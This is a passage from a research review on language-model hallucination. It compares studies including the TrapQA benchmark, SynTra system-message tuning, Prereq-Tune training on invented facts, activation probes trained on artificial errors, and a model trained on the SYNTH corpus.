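*HalluWorld* also provides evidence on whether tools make the compact-model findings irrelevant. A search engine can supply a fact that the model has not memorised, which removes one cause of open-domain errors, but the model still has to report the retrieved text correctly and notice when a later value replaces an earlier one. *HalluWorld* puts the evidence in the prompt, and models still make errors. This supports the claim that closed-domain failures also occur in large models, but the tests examine only answers,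 so they cannot show whether the cause is the same as in the flip-flop models.

### Known facts and wrong answers

If false answers came only from missing or forgotten facts, a model that knows the relevant facts should answer correctly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on production models using a benchmark called TrapQA, with web search and other tools disabled.

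The first part of TrapQA has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Hu and colleagues collected the profiles of 9,090 scientists and used text similarity to select pairs that are easy to confuse. Gemini then wrote a description that fits both people and added a fact that rules out one of them. For example, one question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. The answer is Witten, because Einstein won the prize.

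The experimenters asked in separate conversations whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had. A model that answers both correctly appears to have the knowledge it needs to answer the main question.

| Model | Reasoning | Wrong answers | Wrong answers when both facts were known | Share of wrong answers with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
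| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | High | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53.0% |

The last column can mislead on its own, and the column before it is more informative. Gemini answered both factual questions correctly for over 97% of the pairs, so most of its errors were bound to fall in that group, even though it was rarely wrong there. Lucky guesses also inflate the number of known facts, because a model guessing on two yes-or-no questions gets both right a quarter of the time. But models answered both factual questions wrongly in at most 5.5% of their errors, so not knowing either fact explains few of them.

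When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models could therefore compare two people well when given the facts, but had difficulty recalling the right fact when the question did not ask for it directly.

These results limit what the memory argument can explain, since a fact that a model can state when asked is not missing from its parameters. They are closer to the competition that Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang studied in one-layer transformers, where a word association from training can override the answer in the context. Hu and colleagues propose a similar mechanism. In their model of inference, a prompt activates a correct path and a shortcut, and the ratio between the probabilities of the wrong and the right answer is roughly at least

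(π_s / π_c) · (q_s / q_c)

Here π_s and π_c are the frequencies of the shortcut and the correct path in the training data, and q_s and q_c are the probabilities each path gives to its own answer. If discussions of relativity nearly always mention Einstein, the model could follow that association even when the prompt says the person in question did not formulate the theory.

The derivation assumes that the wording of the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a model that ignores the decisive fact can only rely on frequency. The assumption also cannot hold for most of the questions, because the models answered them correctly. Hu and colleagues accept that it may fail, such as when the two candidates are often discussed together in the training data. By contrast, Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang set the frequency of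 the association themselves in their task, and the trained model still used the context.

In all eight settings, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, for example, was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% otherwise. This is evidence against the simplest version of the frequency account, in which models just favor famous names. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award or a university. Alternatively, fame may strengthen the shortcut but also make it easier to recall the fact that rules the person out. Consistent with this, models that could recall only one of the two facts made more errors when the missing fact was the one that ruled out the wrong scientist.

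The errors could also occur because the models know each fact separately but cannot combine them without writing them down, just as Allen-Zhu's real-text models could not combine one person's birth year with the statement that someone else was born in the same year. The large gains from extended reasoning in Claude and DeepSeek fit this explanation, while the small gain in GPT-5.2 and the slight loss in Gemini do not. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know or control how often each association appeared in training. Hu and colleagues could not measure this in commercial models, and they describe their evidence as behavioural.

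The second part of TrapQA puts the decisive information in the prompt. Its 500 everyday questions resemble one about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A model may recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there. Gemini was wrong on 3.6% of the questions, GPT-5.2 on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek without reasoning on 36.4%. These questions more closely match the conflict between association and context in the one-layer model. Some of the answers are debatable, such as whether to send a message or speak to a lighting operator during a live show. It is also unclear whether choosing the less suitable action is a hallucination, because a model can do so without asserting anything false.

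TrapQA therefore supports the first claim about transfer, that salient associations can lead large models to wrong answers even when the evidence is available. Its results are consistent with the mechanism proposed from small models but do not establish it. The benchmark also cannot show how common such errors are in ordinary use, because its designers deliberately chose people who are easy to confuse with one another and wrong actions that are tempting.

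## Do remedies developed on synthetic tasks work on real text?

Remedies developed on synthetic tasks can reduce hallucinations in real text, but the gains vary widely between models and tasks. Tuned instructions and training methods have transferred to real text better than detectors have. Testing a remedy is easier than proving that small and large models fail for the same reason, because a remedy can help even if nobody knows why.

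### Tuning a system message on lists of names

Training a model directly to write accurate summaries is hard because a person or another language model has to check each one for unsupported claims. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (2023), Jones, Palangi and colleagues avoided this problem with a method called SynTra. They tuned models on a synthetic task that a program can score exactly, then tested them on real documents.

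In the synthetic task, the prompt lists 100 random names, and the model has to copy the first five that start with a given letter. Any name not on the list is a hallucination. The models were Vicuna 1.1 and Orca, two fine-tuned versions of Llama with 13 billion parameters. Before tuning, they gave the exact answer less than 1% of the time, and fewer than 17% of their answers contained only names from the list.

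Jones and colleagues changed only the system message, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. They added ten trainable vectors to it, which the model processes like ten extra tokens. These vectors contain 51,200 numbers, compared with 13 billion weights in the whole model. The written part of the message told both the tuned and untuned models to use only the provided context, so the comparison measures what tuning adds to a careful prompt.

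Training on names alone can also teach a model irrelevant habits. Correct answers to the names task never contain a line break, for example, so a model may learn to avoid line breaks and end other replies too early. To limit such side effects, Jones and colleagues made half of the training examples reading-comprehension questions and penalised any change from the original model's answers to them. The total loss was

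α · L_names + (1 − α) · L_reference

with α set to 0.5. L_reference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the tuned and original models.

They then tested the models on answering search queries, summarizing meetings and writing clinical notes. The table gives the share of outputs in which GPT-4 found at least one unsupported claim. All the tuned models were trained with the reference questions.

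| Model | Part tuned | Search answers | Meeting summaries | Clinical notes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | None | 12.2% | 18.1% | 47.0% | 25.8% |
| Orca | System message | 10.5% | 15.8% | 28.6% | 18.3% |
| Orca | All weights | 19.6% | 28.0% | 47.0% | 31.5% |
| Vicuna | None | 26.2% | 31.4% | 50.2% | 35.9% |
| Vicuna | System message | 24.6% | 33.3% | 42.3% | 33.4% |
| Vicuna | All weights | 21.1% | 29.4% | 50.5% | 33.7% |

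Jones and colleagues report that tuning the system message consistently reduced hallucination, but Vicuna's meeting summaries got slightly worse. About four-fifths of Orca's improvement came from the clinical notes. That is the only reduction from the tuned system message that is clearly larger than sampling error, given 207 to 1,000 test examples per task.

On the names task, tuning all the weights worked better than tuning the system message, but it made Orca hallucinate more on real text. In Vicuna, the two methods had almost the same average. The evidence for tuning only the system message therefore comes mainly from Orca, the only model for which Jones and colleagues searched for good training settings.

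The reference questions mattered most for Vicuna. Without them, tuning the system message raised its average hallucination rate from 35.9% to 48.3%, and tuning all weights raised it to 58.2%.

A model can also make fewer false claims by writing less. To check for this, Jones and colleagues counted the medical terms and quantities in the clinical notes. With the tuned system message, Orca's notes had 19% fewer terms that did not appear in the doctor's conversation with the patient, but only 1% fewer that did. Vicuna's notes had 32% and 15% fewer, so some of its improvement probably came from leaving things out.

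The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. An earlier GPT-4 prompt gave hallucination rates below 3%, which Jones and colleagues considered far too low. They also do not know which features of the names task make it useful. They had first tried reversing the words of a sentence and interleaving two sentences, but the models' mistakes on those tasks did not look like hallucinations.

### Separating facts from skills

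SynTra addresses closed-domain errors, where the answer is in the prompt. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2024) describes SynTra as the closest earlier work to its method, Prereq-Tune, which addresses open-domain errors.

Fine-tuning a model on biographies teaches it how to write one, but also trains it to state facts about people it may know nothing about. Prereq-Tune separates the two lessons. Liu and colleagues applied it to Llama 3, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, using two sets of LoRA matrices:

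1. The knowledge stage trains the first set on facts about invented people, with each fact in 15 different wordings.
2. The skill stage freezes the first set and trains the second to write biographies of the same people.

Training in the second stage, the skill stage, uses θ + Δ_knowledge + Δ_skill, where θ is the original model and Δ_knowledge is the first set of weight changes. Δ_knowledge already supplies the facts in each biography, so the model can learn to retrieve them instead of guessing. Discarding Δ_knowledge after this stage leaves θ + Δ_skill as the finished model.

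To strengthen this lesson, Liu and colleagues made five versions of the knowledge about each person. One version might contain only Avery Linwood's birth year and another only her birthplace. The request for a biography stays the same, but the correct biography contains only the facts in the current version. The people have to be invented because discarding the first set would not remove facts the model learned about real people in pretraining.

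The table compares the results on biographies of real people, medical topics and short factual questions. Another language model checked the biographies and medical answers against Wikipedia.

| Training | Correct claims in biographies | Claims per biography | Correct claims in medical answers | Correct short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on real data | 32.7% | 20.8 | 69.9% | 46.4% |
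| Ordinary fine-tuning on familiar subjects only | 41.2% | 15.4 | 65.9% | 45.3% |
| Prereq-Tune's data without the knowledge stage | 15.4% | 20.6 | 64.4% | 45.0% |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.3% | 16.0 | 74.4% | 47.9% |

Prereq-Tune cut the number of false claims per biography from about 14 with ordinary fine-tuning to about 9, while the number of correct claims stayed at about 7. It also had the highest accuracy when Liu and colleagues compared models that wrote similar numbers of claims. But more than half of its claims about people were still false.

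The gain on short questions was only 1.5 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, which could be due to chance with 2,152 test questions. For this task, the training data also included real facts.

On biographies, adding more invented data improved the results with the knowledge stage but made them worse without it. Without this stage, the same data produced the least accurate model of all.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the trained skill retrieves whatever facts are available. They trained two new knowledge sets containing conflicting facts about invented people. For example, Mira Telka was an astrophysicist in one set and an architect in the other. With either set, the model gave the answer that matched it about 95% of the time. With neither, it did no better than a model trained only on real data.

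The finished model also kept almost none of the invented facts from training. It answered 4.0% of short questions about them correctly, compared with 58.0% for the model trained without a knowledge stage. Prereq-Tune could therefore help by removing the reward for guessing, by keeping new facts from interfering with old ones, or both. The experiments do not show how much each effect contributes.

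Prereq-Tune can also teach a model to say "I don't know". Liu and colleagues left some invented facts out of the knowledge stage and made "I don't know" the correct answer to questions about them. They compared the resulting model with one trained to decline real questions it could not answer. The Prereq-Tune model abstained on 85.6% of unknown questions, and the comparison model on 85.3%. The Prereq-Tune model answered slightly more known questions correctly (54.9% against 53.2%), but it was still too cautious and declined about a third of them. Invented facts therefore worked about as well as real ones for teaching abstention.

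### Detectors trained on artificial errors

Artificial errors are attractive for training detectors because the experimenter decides where they occur. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) tested whether detectors trained on such errors also find a model's natural ones. Their detectors were probes on the activations of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in three tasks: summarising news articles, continuing a conversation using a given fact, and describing a restaurant from a list of attributes.

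For the natural errors, the model wrote the responses and three people marked any unsupported parts. The artificial errors came from human-written responses. In the news task, people had edited the summaries to contradict the articles. In the other two tasks, the experimenters edited the source instead. When a response called Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the century, for example, they changed the source to call him one of the least well known. The probes then read the model's activations as it processed the unchanged response.

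The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The last two columns give the scores for random guessing at the best rate, chosen in advance, and for a simple detector that flags responses that the model gives a low probability.

| Task | Natural errors, trained on natural | Natural errors, trained on artificial | Artificial errors, trained on artificial | Natural errors, guessing | Natural errors, low probability |
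|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Restaurants | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

F1, like AUC-PR, depends on how common errors are. If a share π of responses contain errors, a detector that flags everything has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). About 54% of the restaurant descriptions contained errors, which gives an F1 of 0.70. The probe trained on artificial errors detected errors of that kind almost perfectly, but its F1 of 0.71 on the model's own errors was barely better than flagging every description. Testing it only on artificial errors would not have revealed this failure.

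The news probe did transfer, even with fewer than half as many training examples as the probe trained on natural errors. But it barely beat the low-probability detector, which needs no training beyond choosing a threshold.

Probes trained on natural errors scored 0.90 and 0.94 on artificial errors in the conversation and restaurant tasks. This may be because the artificial errors contained the signals that mark natural ones, along with easier signals that a probe could learn instead. In the news task, however, the probe trained on natural errors scored only 0.17 on edited summaries. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in the instructions for marking errors may have contributed.

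The probes also transferred poorly between tasks, even when trained on natural errors. More varied training data might help, but CH-Wang and colleagues caution that there may be no single hallucination signal for a probe to detect.

### A model trained entirely on synthetic text

A model can also be trained entirely on synthetic data. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that language models generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Most of it is questions with reasoning and answers based on the articles. About 20% of the questions used for memorising facts call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer. Zucchet and colleagues' biographies had no such examples.

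The developers, from the company Pleias and several universities, trained models on SYNTH from scratch, without later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model, which has 13 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. The developers asked this model what it knew about 500 subjects from the training articles and 600 from other Wikipedia articles. The two groups of subjects were similar in popularity and included similar proportions of people.

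Another language model split the answers into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Precision here is the number of supported claims divided by the number of supported and contradicted claims, excluding replies in which the model declined to answer. OLMoE, the comparison model, also uses about 1 billion parameters per token, but it was trained on about 100 times as many tokens, mostly from the web.

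| Subjects | SYNTH model declined | SYNTH model's precision | OLMoE declined | OLMoE's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the SYNTH articles | 20% | 82% | 1% | 83% |
| Outside the SYNTH articles | 67% | 62% | 7% | 81% |
| Outside, and never named in SYNTH | 74% | 55% | 12% | 78% |

The SYNTH model declined to answer far more often when a subject was outside its training articles. Unfamiliar names do not fully explain this, because about half of the held-out subjects were named somewhere in SYNTH, and the model still declined 59% of them. When it did answer, its claims about held-out subjects were less accurate than its claims about subjects it had trained on. Declining therefore reduced the number of false claims but did not make the remaining answers reliable.

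The precision of 62% also leaves out claims that the checker could neither confirm nor refute, which made up more than half of the claims in the model's answers about held-out subjects. Replies that attempted an answer contained 596 contradicted claims, and replies classed as declining contained another 299.

OLMoE's lower abstention rate may be justified, because its web data covered many of the held-out subjects. Its answers about them contained 11 times as many supported claims as the SYNTH model's, and about four times as many contradicted ones.

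Some of the refusals on training subjects may have been justified, because the model trained on less than one full pass through SYNTH and may not have memorised every article.

The experiment does not show that the refusal examples caused the abstention, because the developers did not train a version without them. OLMoE differs in too many other ways to serve as a control.

The smaller SYNTH models use symbols in their reasoning to mark high and low confidence. In the 321-million-parameter model, 35% of claims were supported when high-confidence symbols were more common, and 25% when low-confidence symbols were. In the smallest model, with 56 million parameters, 17% of claims were supported in both cases, though it made slightly fewer claims when low-confidence symbols were more common.

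SYNTH is a middle case between toy tasks and production models. As with the synthetic biographies, the developers control the training data and could search all 78 million training examples for the held-out names. But the facts are real and connected, so when an article is missing, some of its facts may still appear elsewhere in the data or be possible to infer. The answers are also free text, so another language model has to judge them. Unlike most production models, the SYNTH models had no web data, reinforcement learning or search tools, and it is unclear whether they would still abstain in the same way if these were added.

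### What carries over?

SynTra taught models to use only information in the prompt, and this behaviour carried over to real tasks that also required it, although their texts were much longer and more varied than a list of names. With Prereq-Tune, it is mainly the training procedure that carries over. Researchers can repeat it with new invented facts for each task, so the data can match the kind of answer they want.

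For a detector to work on real text, the artificial errors used to develop it have to produce the same internal signals as natural ones. This requirement is harder to meet than those for the names task and the invented biographies, which did not have to imitate the errors that models make on real text.

The facts in SYNTH were real, so the developers did not need to transfer factual knowledge from an artificial world. They did need the model to generalize from the refusal examples in training and decline questions about subjects it had never trained on. It did so only partly, since it still gave inaccurate answers about held-out subjects.

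Both SynTra and Prereq-Tune also needed a safeguard to keep the model from learning the wrong things from synthetic data. SynTra used the reference questions, and Prereq-Tune used the separate knowledge stage. Without these safeguards, Vicuna and the biography model performed worse than their baselines. The probes had no comparable safeguard, which may be one reason they transferred badly.

However, training procedures do not always transfer better than detectors. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on injected errors, and those models often missed real errors even on the same task. The four studies in this section also used different models and measures, so their results cannot establish which remedies generally transfer best.
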